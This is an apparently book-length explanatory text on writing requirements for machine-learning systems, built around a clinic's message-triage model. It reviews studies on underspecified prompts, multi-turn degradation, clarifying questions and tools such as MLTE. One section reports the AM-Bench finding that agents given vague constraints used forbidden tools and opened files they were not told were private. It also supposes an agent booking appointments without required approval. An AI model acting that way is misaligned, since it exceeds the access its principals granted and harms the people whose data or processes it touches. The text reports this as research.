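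Seventy-six percent of respondents had trouble defining such requirements in at least some of their projects. Nineteen of 25 agreed that missing baselines make these qualities hard to measure, and 25 of 27 said measurement depends on context. Interviewees could measure accuracy with standard formulas but found fairness and explainability hard to quantify. One had to invent ad hoc measures for usability.

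Part of the trouble is that each word can mean several things. The survey defined fairness as a system's ability to operate "in a fair and unbiased manner", which nobody could test. Respondents also disagreed about how important fairness is. On a scale of 1 to 5, those who worked in both industry and research rated it 4.38 on average, and those who worked only in industry rated it 3.11, though each group had only about ten people.

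None of the three methods defines what fairness should mean at the clinic. If the model's recall is 95% for messages in English and 85% for messages in Spanish, it may still meet a limit on total harm because there are so few Spanish messages. Comparing the model with the nurses is a poor test if the nurses overlook the same patients. Adding up gains and losses ignores who bears them. The staff first have to decide which groups to compare and which error to compare them on. They can then require, for example, that recall for Spanish be within three percentage points of recall for English, but it is difficult to collect enough urgent messages in Spanish to check this.

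To decide how explainable a model should be, a team needs to know who will use the explanation and for what. A nurse may want to know which words triggered a flag so that she can dismiss a false alarm quickly, and the team could time her with and without that information. A regulator may want to know how the model works in general. Making a model explainable can also reduce its accuracy. A data scientist in finance told Vogelsang and Borg that the team often restricts its models so that people can understand them, which reduces predictive power, and that customers usually prefer this. If the team had set a minimum accuracy for those customers without considering explainability, it would have set it too high.

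Retrainability, the ability to produce a new model from new data, is hard to specify because it concerns models that don't exist yet. An interviewee in the study by Habibullah and colleagues called it a new kind of requirement, covering when to retrain, how, and on which data. Testing the current model doesn't measure it, and there is no human performance to compare it with. The clinic can still require a rehearsal in which the team receives 500 newly labelled messages and has two weeks to deliver a retrained model that passes the same tests as the old one. This checks a procedure, and the two-week limit is as much a matter of judgment as any other threshold.

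### Thresholds that wait for a trial

The team may arrive at a threshold that no model can reach, and the team cannot know that before a trial. It can therefore reasonably set a provisional threshold, build a simple first model, and revise the threshold after seeing the model's results.

A team risks turning a trial model's result into the requirement. If the model reaches a recall of 94% and somebody remarks that this is quite good, the team might write 94% into the specification. The model then passes, but the test no longer shows whether its performance is good enough. A team with no agreed threshold, like the one that built the Brazilian classifier, is at greater risk because nobody can point to an earlier number that was changed.

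It helps to separate the minimum acceptable performance from the target. The minimum follows from harm or cost, so the team can write it down before the trial, and a disappointing score is no reason to lower it. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that human performance might seem too hard a standard for the models, but they kept it when none of the 13 passed. The target depends on how much better than the minimum the team wants the model to be, and the trial is the best guide for setting it.

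*JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that program the visible part of web applications, has an acceptance rule with a similar division. An agent's work on a core task must satisfy every mandatory criterion and also reach a completion score of 0.8. The benchmark's makers chose this threshold based on results from the public set of tasks, and they also report how the outcome changes with other thresholds.

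A trial can also give a team good reason to change the minimum if it reveals something about the world. The nurses may find that dismissing a false alarm takes ten seconds instead of the two minutes they feared, so they can accept a higher w. Or the clinic may be unable to get recall above 94% when its limit on harm requires 98.3%. If the nurses start reading all unflagged messages every hour, perhaps only one missed message in 200 will lead to serious harm instead of one in 50. The model can then miss 200 messages a year, which lowers the required recall to 93.2%. The trial model now passes, but only as long as someone reads those messages every hour.

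## What prompts leave out, and what the omissions cost

The clinic can set a minimum standard only for requirements it knows about. If its programmers use a language model, the prompt may be the only written list of those requirements, as it was for many of the agent teams that Cannavale and colleagues interviewed. If a requirement is missing from the prompt, then either someone knows it but hasn't written it down, or nobody knows it.

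Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits an essential requirement, so that several inconsistent behaviours comply with it. (D'Amour and colleagues used the same word for training data that many different models fit equally well.) Their example is a prompt for a travel adviser, with instructions to give personal recommendations in a friendly tone, ask about unclear preferences, and not handle bookings. A user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. One answer might give only an itinerary, and another might add that the traveller may need a visa and should expect heavy rain. Both comply with the prompt, but a traveller who gets the first could be turned away at the border for lack of a visa.

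People who use a chatbot for themselves can usually tolerate gaps in their prompts, because they see the answer and can ask again. But a developer's prompt has to work for thousands of people whose questions the developer will never read.

### Sixty requirements, half of them unstated

To measure the harm from leaving requirements out of prompts, Yang and colleagues chose three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining program code and writing product descriptions. They took some requirements from prompts that companies and developers had published. They used GPT-4o to generate others, both from failures it predicted and from mistakes three smaller models had made. After removing near duplicates, they had 117 candidates. Three people per task marked the ones they thought important, and the final set had 20 requirements for each task.

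Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. The models answered 100 test inputs with each prompt. Either a short program or a second language model then checked every answer against all 20 requirements, including those the prompt left out. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with about 96% of them.

The main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. When a prompt left a requirement out, the share of answers that met it fell by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But models often did the right thing without being told. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers, which the researchers counted as guessing it. The rate varied a good deal with the kind of requirement:

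| Kind of requirement | How often models guessed it |
|---|---|
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Concerns format | 70.7% |
| Concerns content | 39.9% |
| Concerns style | 32.0% |
| Came from published prompts | 65.2% |
| Came from GPT-4o's brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Came from smaller models' mistakes | 21.5% |

The overall 41.1% therefore depends heavily on which requirements the researchers listed. They took the largest group, 25 of the 60, from things models had got wrong, so models tend to miss them. When they repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson plans, models guessed only 25.1%. The clinic can't use either figure to predict how many of its own unstated requirements a model would meet.

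Developers' prompts mostly stated things that models would have done anyway. Only three of the 21 requirements from those prompts were conditional, although conditional requirements most needed stating. A model can put a summary at the top of every answer by default, but to warn about the weather it has to detect that a particular trip in a particular month calls for a warning, and that the developer wants one.

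The experiment probably understates how often models miss conditional requirements, because the checker counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply to an input. If only 30 of the 100 questions involved visas, a model that never mentioned them would still have scored 70% on the visa requirement. A requirement that applied to only one question would have counted as guessed even if the model had failed on that question.

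Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently from one version to the next. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama, using the same prompts. Most updates left a requirement's results unchanged or improved them. But results got worse by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt did not ask for product descriptions that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version.

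The real difference in risk may be larger, because more of the unstated requirements were seldom met to begin with, and those can't get much worse. Suppose the clinic's prompt says only "flag urgent messages", and the current model happens to flag messages from relatives. The next version may stop doing so, and since nobody will have edited the prompt, nobody will have a reason to run the tests again.

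### Why developers find the gaps late

Many developers start with a short prompt, look at some outputs, and add an instruction whenever something annoys them. Yang and colleagues calculated how many outputs a developer has to read to have a 95% chance of discovering a missing requirement in this way:

N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p_relevant · p_violated · p_noticed)

The three probabilities are that the requirement applies to an input, that the model then violates it, and that the developer notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time, and the developer notices every violation, the product is 0.1 and the developer has to read 29 outputs. If the developer notices only half of the violations, they have to read 59.

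The third probability can be zero. A programmer who reads messages one by one, without the patients' names, would never discover the doctor's rule about a third headache message in a week.

### What happens when a prompt states everything

Models meet stated requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, so writing down every requirement the team can think of is an imperfect remedy. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated one, five, ten or 19 of the 20 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

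About 11% of requirement pairs conflicted, by the researchers' measure. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe error handling or the libraries that the code depends on. Compliance also fell for some requirements that had no obvious conflict with another. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%, and the researchers attribute such cases to the models' limited capacity for following many instructions at once.

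They conclude that stating every requirement hurts performance, but their figures show only a fall relative to a prompt with a single requirement, which no real product could use. A more relevant comparison is with a prompt that states half the list. In the health and lesson-planning tasks, such prompts met 83.6% of the stated requirements and 59.5% of the unstated ones, or about 72% of the whole list. Prompts with 19 requirements met 78.5% of those 19, which is at least 74.6% of the whole list even if the remaining one was never met. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments may not have used the same models, but it suggests that a long prompt meets more requirements than one that omits half of them at random.

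A team can do better by choosing what to omit. Yang and colleagues tested two ways to automate that choice. Both start from the full list of requirements and score each candidate prompt by how many of them its outputs meet, including those the prompt doesn't state. The first, COPRO-R, adapts an optimiser called COPRO, which has a language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. COPRO-R replaces the original's general mark out of ten for each output with a score based on the individual requirements.

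The second method changes which requirements the prompt includes but not how they are worded. It represents a prompt as a list, r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), where each rᵢ is 1 if the prompt states that requirement and 0 if it does not, and searches for the list with the highest average score f(r). Twenty requirements allow about a million combinations, but the optimiser could try only nine. After each trial, a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to pick another promising combination.

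The researchers ran these methods on the 19-requirement prompts with Llama 3.3, the weaker of the two models at following long lists. The scores are the average share of requirements met:

| | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Choosing what to state | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

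The two requirements-aware methods gained 4.8 points on average, and the one that chose what to state also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The gains were uneven, and for travel advice they were smaller than the variation between prompts. COPRO-R also costs more per trial because it checks every requirement separately. When the researchers spent the same money on more trials of ordinary COPRO for the code task, it came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R but took almost three times as long. The evidence that optimisers need the detailed list is therefore weaker than the table suggests, although somebody still needs the list to check whether the product meets it.

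Leaving out requirements the model already meets shortens the prompt, but an update can break them without anyone noticing. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the full list of requirements whenever the model or prompt changes. If the clinic's programmers delete "flag messages from relatives" because the model flags them anyway, they should keep the test for it. They also need a list of requirements outside the prompt, because otherwise deleting the instruction removes the only record of the requirement.

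### Can people learn to state requirements?

An optimiser can rearrange requirements, but a person has to supply them. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether novices can learn to write such requirements. They propose requirement-oriented prompt engineering (ROPE), in which people concentrate on saying what they want and leave the phrasing and other tricks to software.

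They randomly assigned 30 people with little experience of prompting to two groups of 15. Before and after the training, each participant studied two existing applications, a simple game (such as a customised tic-tac-toe) and a chatbot (such as a travel adviser), and wrote prompts to reproduce them. Experts had listed the requirements for each application in advance. A participant's score averaged two percentages: the share of those requirements that the prompt described correctly, and the share of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

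The training lasted 40 minutes. The ROPE group practised on Tetris and an email proofreader without writing any prompts. They described what each application should do, and a tutoring program compared their description with the experts' list. If they forgot the title above the Tetris board, they might get a question about what was on top of the board. If they wrote only that keys should move the pieces, they could be shown a game in which pieces moved upwards. The other group watched a 20-minute video about prompting and then practised with ChatGPT.

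The ROPE group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group's rose only 0.7 points from 24.8%. Most of the improvement came from a drop in omissions, from 5.6 to 3.2 per person. Wrong or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. When participants could later revise a prompt after seeing its output, eight of the 15 in the ROPE group made meaningful changes to the requirements, compared with two in the control group. Most of the others in the control group changed only the wording or nothing.

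The experiment shows that this training works better than a video and unguided practice, but not why. The ROPE group received immediate corrections based on an expert's list, while the control group had only ChatGPT's outputs to learn from. People who got equally detailed corrections on some other aspect of prompting might have improved too. The task was also easier than real elicitation in one respect, because participants had to notice and describe requirements that were all visible in the examples, whereas the clinic's manager has no finished product to copy. Even so, the trained group scored only 41%.

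Better requirements tended to accompany better outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two scores for GPT-4o, where 1 is a perfect match. Omissions were associated with worse outputs (−0.49), but wrong or ambiguous requirements were not (0.05). Ma and colleagues infer that models can correct inaccuracies but have difficulty filling in what is missing. The evidence is stronger for the claim about omissions, because participants wrote so few wrong or ambiguous requirements that the study could hardly have detected their effect. The researchers also deliberately included requirements that models do not meet by default, which makes omissions do more harm than they would in a routine task.

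The link varied, and it was almost absent when GPT-4o wrote the game Connect 4. The model sometimes produced a text version and sometimes a graphical one. The text version always showed whose turn it was, even if the prompt did not mention it. The graphical version did so for only one of the six participants who had described that requirement correctly.

Ma and colleagues then ran everyone's prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular optimiser, which improved them by adding an average of half a missing requirement per participant. For example, it often added that the game should announce a tie, which nearly anyone would want. With its help, the control group's gain rose to 7.3 points, still far below the ROPE group's unaided 19.1. It never added "cross out the winning cells", in any of 51 opportunities, because nothing in the prompts suggested that this game did so. It also introduced mistakes.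 Four of the five participants who asked for a list lettered A, B, C got a numbered one instead.

### Requirements revealed one at a time

People often discover their requirements during a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cope when requirements arrive in pieces. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, covering six tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into several parts. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must calculate how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn.

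Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received the facts gradually rather than all at once. The split wording does not explain the drop, since models that received all the pieces in one message did 95% as well as with the original instruction. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the gradual version, in which a model could attempt an answer at every turn and got credit for its best one.

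Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's results in its best runs fell by only about 15%, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer before they had the facts, assuming whatever was missing, and then built on their wrong answers when the facts arrived. In a smaller test with two models, Laban and colleagues found the same pattern when they split an instruction into just two parts.

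On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when given the complete instruction and 59.1% when given the requirements gradually over a conversation. Adding a final message that restated all the requirements raised the lower score to 76.6%. Someone who has worked out what they want over a long chat will probably get better results by asking for a summary of the requirements, correcting it, and starting a new conversation with it.

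The experiment is a better measure of how models handle gradual information than of how people give it. Real users may state most of what they want at the start, and they also change their minds, which the simulated user never did. Writing the complete instruction is also unrealistic for someone who doesn't yet know what to put in it.

### What the models of 2026 do

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the loss in conversation has since become smaller. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found an average drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Training can reduce the loss further. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer a request given in pieces as they would if they had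 it all at once, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete requests.

In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents in longer dialogues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The researchers warn that part of the drop may come from their scoring, which hid earlier evidence from the judge.

Long lists of instructions still cause trouble. In July 2026, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as words to include or avoid and an exact opening sentence. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them, whatever the layout of the prompt. This measure is much stricter than the one used for GPT-4o, so the worse-sounding result doesn't show that these models followed instructions less well. A model that followed each rule 94% of the time, independently of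 the others, would get all 80 right only about once in 140 attempts, and a model that always broke one rule would score zero. The five models included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not the strongest ones now available.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that all seven models tested followed rules less well when the rules were further down the list, and also less well later in an answer. The clinic should therefore be wary of adding each new requirement to the end of its prompt, and should test the last few especially carefully.

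A model could also fill gaps in a prompt by asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents office tasks with information missing and a tool for asking the user about it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average.

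Newer models do not reliably ask about missing requirements either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had agents operate a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in less than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24% concerned something the user had omitted, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

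Agents do much better when someone tells them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks built from programming jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents were instructed to clarify the request with a simulated client before writing any code. Starting from that conversation, each agent then built the software in one run and answered questions about what the client wanted in a separate run. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. The other eight models passed between 39 and 63.

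These scores are much higher than the 32% of hidden requirements that the best model uncovered in the February study by Jin and colleagues, but the two are hard to compare because the Upwork questions also covered requirements that an agent could find in the request or the files it received. GPT-6 Astra may also have had a small advantage, because the researchers had used it to identify the requirements. In both studies, the simulated client knew everything it wanted from the start. But in the original conversations with real clients, about 31% of the requirements that came up after the first request appeared after the first quarter of the conversation.

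### Gaps that give the model no reason to ask

Some omissions stop an agent from finishing, and others let it finish in a way the user would have forbidden. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 tasks with complete instructions and removed the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it may open), or made them vague. Five models ran each version under four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the material it sees, for 20,160 runs in total.

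When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate fell 57.2 percentage points below the rate with complete instructions. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have noticed almost nothing wrong. But the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The researchers had put forbidden tools within the agents' reach, so violations would be less common in many real settings.

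Huang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if agents had received the complete instructions whenever they asked a question. Much of the unfinished work would have succeeded, but most of the constraint violations would have remained. This makes sense because an agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while an agent that hasn't been told a file is private can open it without asking. If the clinic's agent can book appointments and nobody has said that a nurse must approve them, it may well book them. The clinic should state such limits first, however capable the model is, and preferably withhold the booking tool as well.

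### What better models can and cannot supply

Some of the problems in these experiments come from the limits of the models. A better model should follow longer lists, recover from its early mistakes in a conversation, and guess more of the requirements that follow from general knowledge, such as that a travel adviser should mention visas. Yang and colleagues already found that o3-mini guessed more requirements than Llama 3.3. The figures of 79.7% and 85.0% for prompts with 19 requirements should not guide the choice of a model today.

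Other requirements come from decisions that are unavailable to a model unless someone states them. Medical knowledge doesn't determine whether a particular clinic wants a flag for a patient whose insulin runs out on Friday, or how many false alarms its nurses will accept. When Ma and colleagues ran their participants' prompts on o3-mini instead of GPT-4o, the ROPE group's gain grew from 19 to 23 points, and the correlation between requirements and outputs rose from 0.71 to 0.80. In that comparison, stating the requirements helped more with the better model.

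Coding agents show a similar divide. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) finds that they identify the intent and scope of a request most reliably and do worse on a project's own conventions, such as how its code is organised and what its data mean. An agent can find some of these conventions by reading the project, but others may be known only to the developers.

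Some of the instability after updates falls into each group. If nearly every user wants a visa warning, successive models should converge on giving one. But if half of all developers want three recommendations and half want ten, no default suits everyone, and a new version may switch from one to the other even if it is better overall.

A programmer who builds the clinic's product with an agent can take the agent's questions to the doctors. Once the product is running, the model reads messages at three in the morning, when the only person it could ask is the patient, who cannot decide the clinic's policy. So the questions have to come up during development. One way to raise them is to run the same prompt on 200 old messages with two different models and show the doctors every message on which the models disagree. Some disagreements will be mistakes, but others will reveal a choice that the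 prompt left open. The method fails when both models make the same assumption. If neither flags the third message about a headache, only someone who knows the patient will notice the omission.

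## Written requirements as a document that several professions share

Once the clinic's doctors have decided that a third message about a headache counts as urgent, someone has to record the decision where both nurses and programmers will see it. The prompt is a poor place because the nurses never see it and the programmers may shorten it next month. The doctors' notes are also a poor place because programmers won't look there for a rule that the tests have to check.

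Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for a document or other artifact that several professions can each use in their own way while still referring to the same thing. A floor plan is an example. An electrician reads it for the sockets and a buyer reads it for the size of the bedrooms, but if they argue about a wall, they mean the same wall. Written requirements can work like this too. The clinic's record might contain the sentence "During opening hours, the software flags at least 98.3% of urgent messages within a minute of arrival". Each profession puts something into that sentence and takes something out:

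| | What they contribute | What they need from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses | Which messages are urgent, and what happens to patients after a miss | Which patients the software does not protect |
| Data scientists | How to measure the 98.3%, and on which messages | A target for training and testing |
| Software engineers | Whether the clinic's machines can meet the one-minute limit | The form in which messages arrive and flags leave, and the time allowed |
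| Manager | Who accepts the product, and who may change the sentence | Grounds for accepting or refusing it |

Writing the requirements for a model can require a business owner, a data scientist and an engineer. *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim and Lima, 2024) reports on group discussions with five data scientists and two software engineers. One data scientist said that a team may assume it has to avoid false positives until the business owner explains that false negatives are the problem, and the team then has to choose another metric. The same person imagined a business owner asking for a certain accuracy and speed. In that example, the data scientist knows how to reach the accuracy, but it may take an engineer to work out whether the available machines are fast enough.

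### From negotiation to evidence

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is a procedure for producing such a record, with free software to support it. Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), in *MLTEing Models*, who worked for the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University, designed it in five steps:

1. **Negotiation.** The model's developers and the people who will use it agree on an accuracy goal, a metric and a baseline to beat.
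2. **First evaluation.** The developers train and test the model, and repeat this until it beats the baseline.
3. **Second negotiation.** Everyone agrees on qualities beyond accuracy, such as robustness, fairness and running costs.
4. **Evidence.** For each quality, the developers choose a measurement, run it, save the result and compare it with the range they agreed to accept.
5. **Report.** The software combines the requirements and the results in a document that people can read.

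At the clinic, the fourth step might deal with response time. The programmers send 1,000 old messages through the system and record how long each takes. If the slowest takes 40 seconds and the agreed limit is 60, the saved result is evidence that the system meets the requirement, and anyone who doubts it later can repeat the measurement.

Maffey and colleagues place one negotiation before the first evaluation and another after it because a project's performance goals often change during early experiments. This order also saves effort, since there is little point in arguing about memory use before anyone knows whether a model can do the task.

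In the current version of MLTE, 2.6.0, negotiation is continuous, and the team reopens it whenever information is missing, expectations prove unrealistic or a test result falls short. A catalogue of reusable tests also lets developers adapt code that others have written.

If the model does not beat the baseline, the team is supposed to check whether the agreed record needs to change, and then retrain. The team could use this step to lower the baseline to whatever the model can reach, so the clinic should keep the old figure beside the new one, with the reason for the change.

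For the second negotiation, the team needs a way to think of qualities beyond accuracy. Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, provide a list, which is now part of MLTE. They collected 163 entries from three international standards and two studies, merged duplicates, and kept only qualities that a team can test on the learned component by itself. This left 30 qualities in seven groups. They dropped scalability, for example, because a product's ability to handle ten times as many users depends mainly on the servers around the model. The model affects scalability through its speed, which is on the list.

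They then surveyed 22 invited practitioners. When they asked which properties people usually test or should test, 24 of the 128 answers concerned prediction quality, while most other properties came up only once or twice. That supports using a list, because people evidently don't think of the same things unprompted. The respondents also disagreed about how important it is to test for fairness or for risks to health and safety. If people like them filled in the clinic's record without a doctor in the room, they might leave those rows blank.

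All 22 respondents agreed that considering such qualities reveals problems that would otherwise appear only in production. This is weak evidence because the survey offered them a favourable statement to agree with. More than half also knew quality attributes only from reading or not at all, so many were saying what they expected, not what they had experienced.

### The clinic's negotiation card

The agreements go into a form called the negotiation card. In the current version, the MLTE card has four parts, which cover the system, the data, the model and the requirements that the system places on the model. A shortened card for the clinic might look like this:

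| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | Goal | Patients who need a clinician within the hour get one |
| | Metric | Recall on messages that doctors marked urgent, at least 98.3% |
| | Baseline | The list of danger words finds 70% |
| | Usage context | Nurses phone patients from a list with flagged messages at the top |
| | False positive risk | A nurse interrupts other work for nothing |
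| | False negative risk | A patient waits; about one miss in 50 leads to serious harm |
| Data | Source | Two years of messages from the patient website, all from adults |
| | Labels and distribution | Urgent 2%, other 98% |
| | Labelling method | Nurses marked messages on duty; doctors reviewed 500 |
| | Policies | Health information, which must stay on the clinic's own server |
| Model | Input | The message, and the same patient's messages from the past week |
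| | Output | Flag or no flag, with the words that triggered it |
| | Production computing | One server without a graphics processor |
| Requirements | Response time | A patient sends a message during opening hours; the model decides on it within one minute |

When the fields are filled in side by side, readers can see connections they would miss in separate documents. The doctor's rule about headaches appears under "Input", where an engineer will see that the software has to fetch earlier messages. The word "adults" under "Source" should worry any clinic staff who know that the clinic now treats children.

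The last row is a quality attribute scenario, a format that software architects use to make vague wishes testable. The team names the quality and then fills in five slots: an event, its source, the circumstances, what should happen, and how to measure it. Here the event is a message, the source is a patient, the circumstances are opening hours, the model should decide whether to flag the message, and the measure is whether it does so within one minute. People most easily forget the circumstances. At eight on Monday morning, the software may have to process a whole weekend's messages at once and may take ten minutes instead of the usual two seconds, so the team can write a second scenario for Mondays.

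The word "baseline" can mislead, because beating the baseline shows only that the project is worth continuing, and the team should not mistake it for acceptance. The official instructions give the example of a voice recognition model with a target of more than 90% accuracy and a baseline of about 60%, which is how well people do. A model that scored 65% would move on to the next stage, although it would be far below the target. A model that found 75% of the clinic's urgent messages would likewise beat the word list but fall far short of the doctors' limit.

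The card also has no fields for who owns it, who accepts the finished model, or which inputs the product will not handle. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) adapts the card for people who label data and adds a field for who owns the document, how they number its versions, and how others learn of changes. It pairs the adapted card with a template for individual labelling rules, which cover ordinary cases, difficult cases and exceptions. For the clinic, a rule for a difficult case might be "if a relative writes on the patient's behalf, mark the message as if the patient had written it", and an exception might be "if you can't read the language, leave the message unmarked and pass it to the supervisor".

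Rules like these would address the trouble that one of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees had with labelling companies that read the same specification differently. But the evaluation so far is preliminary. Peng and colleagues applied their forms to one case from the car industry and compared them with 18 known types of labelling error. Such a comparison can show that a form has a place for the missing information, but not that labellers who use it make fewer mistakes.

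### Two ways to find what the record lacks

A form with good headings still depends on people thinking of what to put under them. PerSpecML, which Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, developed in Brazil, addresses this with a diagram of 59 concerns for a team to discuss before it writes anything. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts 60 in a later version and describes the five perspectives that group them:

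- system objectives: what the product is for and how to judge its success;
- user experience: how people interact with the product and perceive it;
- infrastructure: the technology that the model runs on;
- model: how the team trains, evaluates and maintains it;
- data: sources, quality and governance.

The discussion moves from what people need to what somebody has to build. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) gives the example that if users need to understand why a model made a decision, the team has to consider explainability. The team then records the resulting requirement in a template. At the clinic, the user-experience perspective would probably lead someone to ask how a nurse dismisses a false alarm, and whether a colleague can see that she has done so. The negotiation card has no field specifically for this. Villamizar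 and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, since PerSpecML helps people decide what to discuss and MLTE helps them measure what they have agreed.

Researchers tested PerSpecML in two university courses, with practitioners in a research and development programme, and in two case studies at a large Brazilian online retailer. Participants' opinions of its usefulness and ease of use improved from one study to the next. The researchers revised the method throughout, so the later version may well have been better, but the later participants were also different people in different jobs. Favourable opinions of the method are also weak evidence about the products that people went on to build with it.

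A team can also wait for failures and use them to correct the written record. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose this approach in *From Failure to Alignment*. They call it REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail) and build on Zave and Jackson's formula. A failure under conditions that the product is meant to handle proves that the requirements, the domain assumptions and the specification do not fit together, and the team has to find out which to change.

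Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. A program generated scenarios by combining a pedestrian, an environment and a behaviour. The researchers then separated failures inside the intended conditions from those outside them, such as extreme fog, and grouped the remaining failures by what had prevented success. The system consistently failed to brake for children, for instance, because they look small to the camera. They tried five kinds of repair:

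| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 more examples of children | In normal weather, collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% |
| Training on 50 corrected failures | Hardly any effect |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
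| Rewriting the requirement | The record now states limits for visibility, speed of detection and confidence |

The gentle braking is a good argument for a shared record. A data scientist working alone would probably have kept improving the detector, but a change to the ordinary control software prevented most of the collisions without any retraining. The clinic could similarly have someone read unflagged messages every hour, which neither the data scientist nor the engineer has the authority to arrange.

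The figures need caution. Some of the improvement may have come from the detector getting used to the simulator, since the extra pictures of children came from the same simulator as the tests, while the original detector had learned from ordinary photographs. The fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, but it took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time. They also state that their results do not separate the effect of REAL from that of the repairs, and an engineer could have trained the detector on more pictures of children without using REAL.

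### Turning existing documents into requirements

A team that uses someone else's model or data may receive documentation with it. A model card briefly describes a model, its intended use, its performance and its limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset and also explains how its makers collected the data.

In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) tried to turn the contents of ten model cards and ten datasheets into requirements. They judged that 83% of the sentences in an average model card and 88% in an average datasheet were relevant to requirements. These figures are high partly because they counted anything about a model's purpose, abilities, performance or limits as relevant. They also looked for good examples, so ordinary model cards may contain less relevant information.

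They then rewrote the relevant sentences using three established templates. EARS offers a few fixed sentence patterns, such as "When [something happens], the [system] shall [do something]". Rupp's template is similar but also allows "should" and "may". Volere is a form with fields for the requirement, the reason for it, a test of whether the product meets it, and related facts such as risks.

One conversion, in Rupp's template, started from the datasheet for a collection of chest X-rays:

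- **Datasheet:** the makers left out all images that contained protected health information.
- **Requirement:** if an image contains protected health information of any type, the dataset shall exclude it.

This works well because it turns a sentence about the past into a rule that the clinic could apply to any new images it adds and that people could check.

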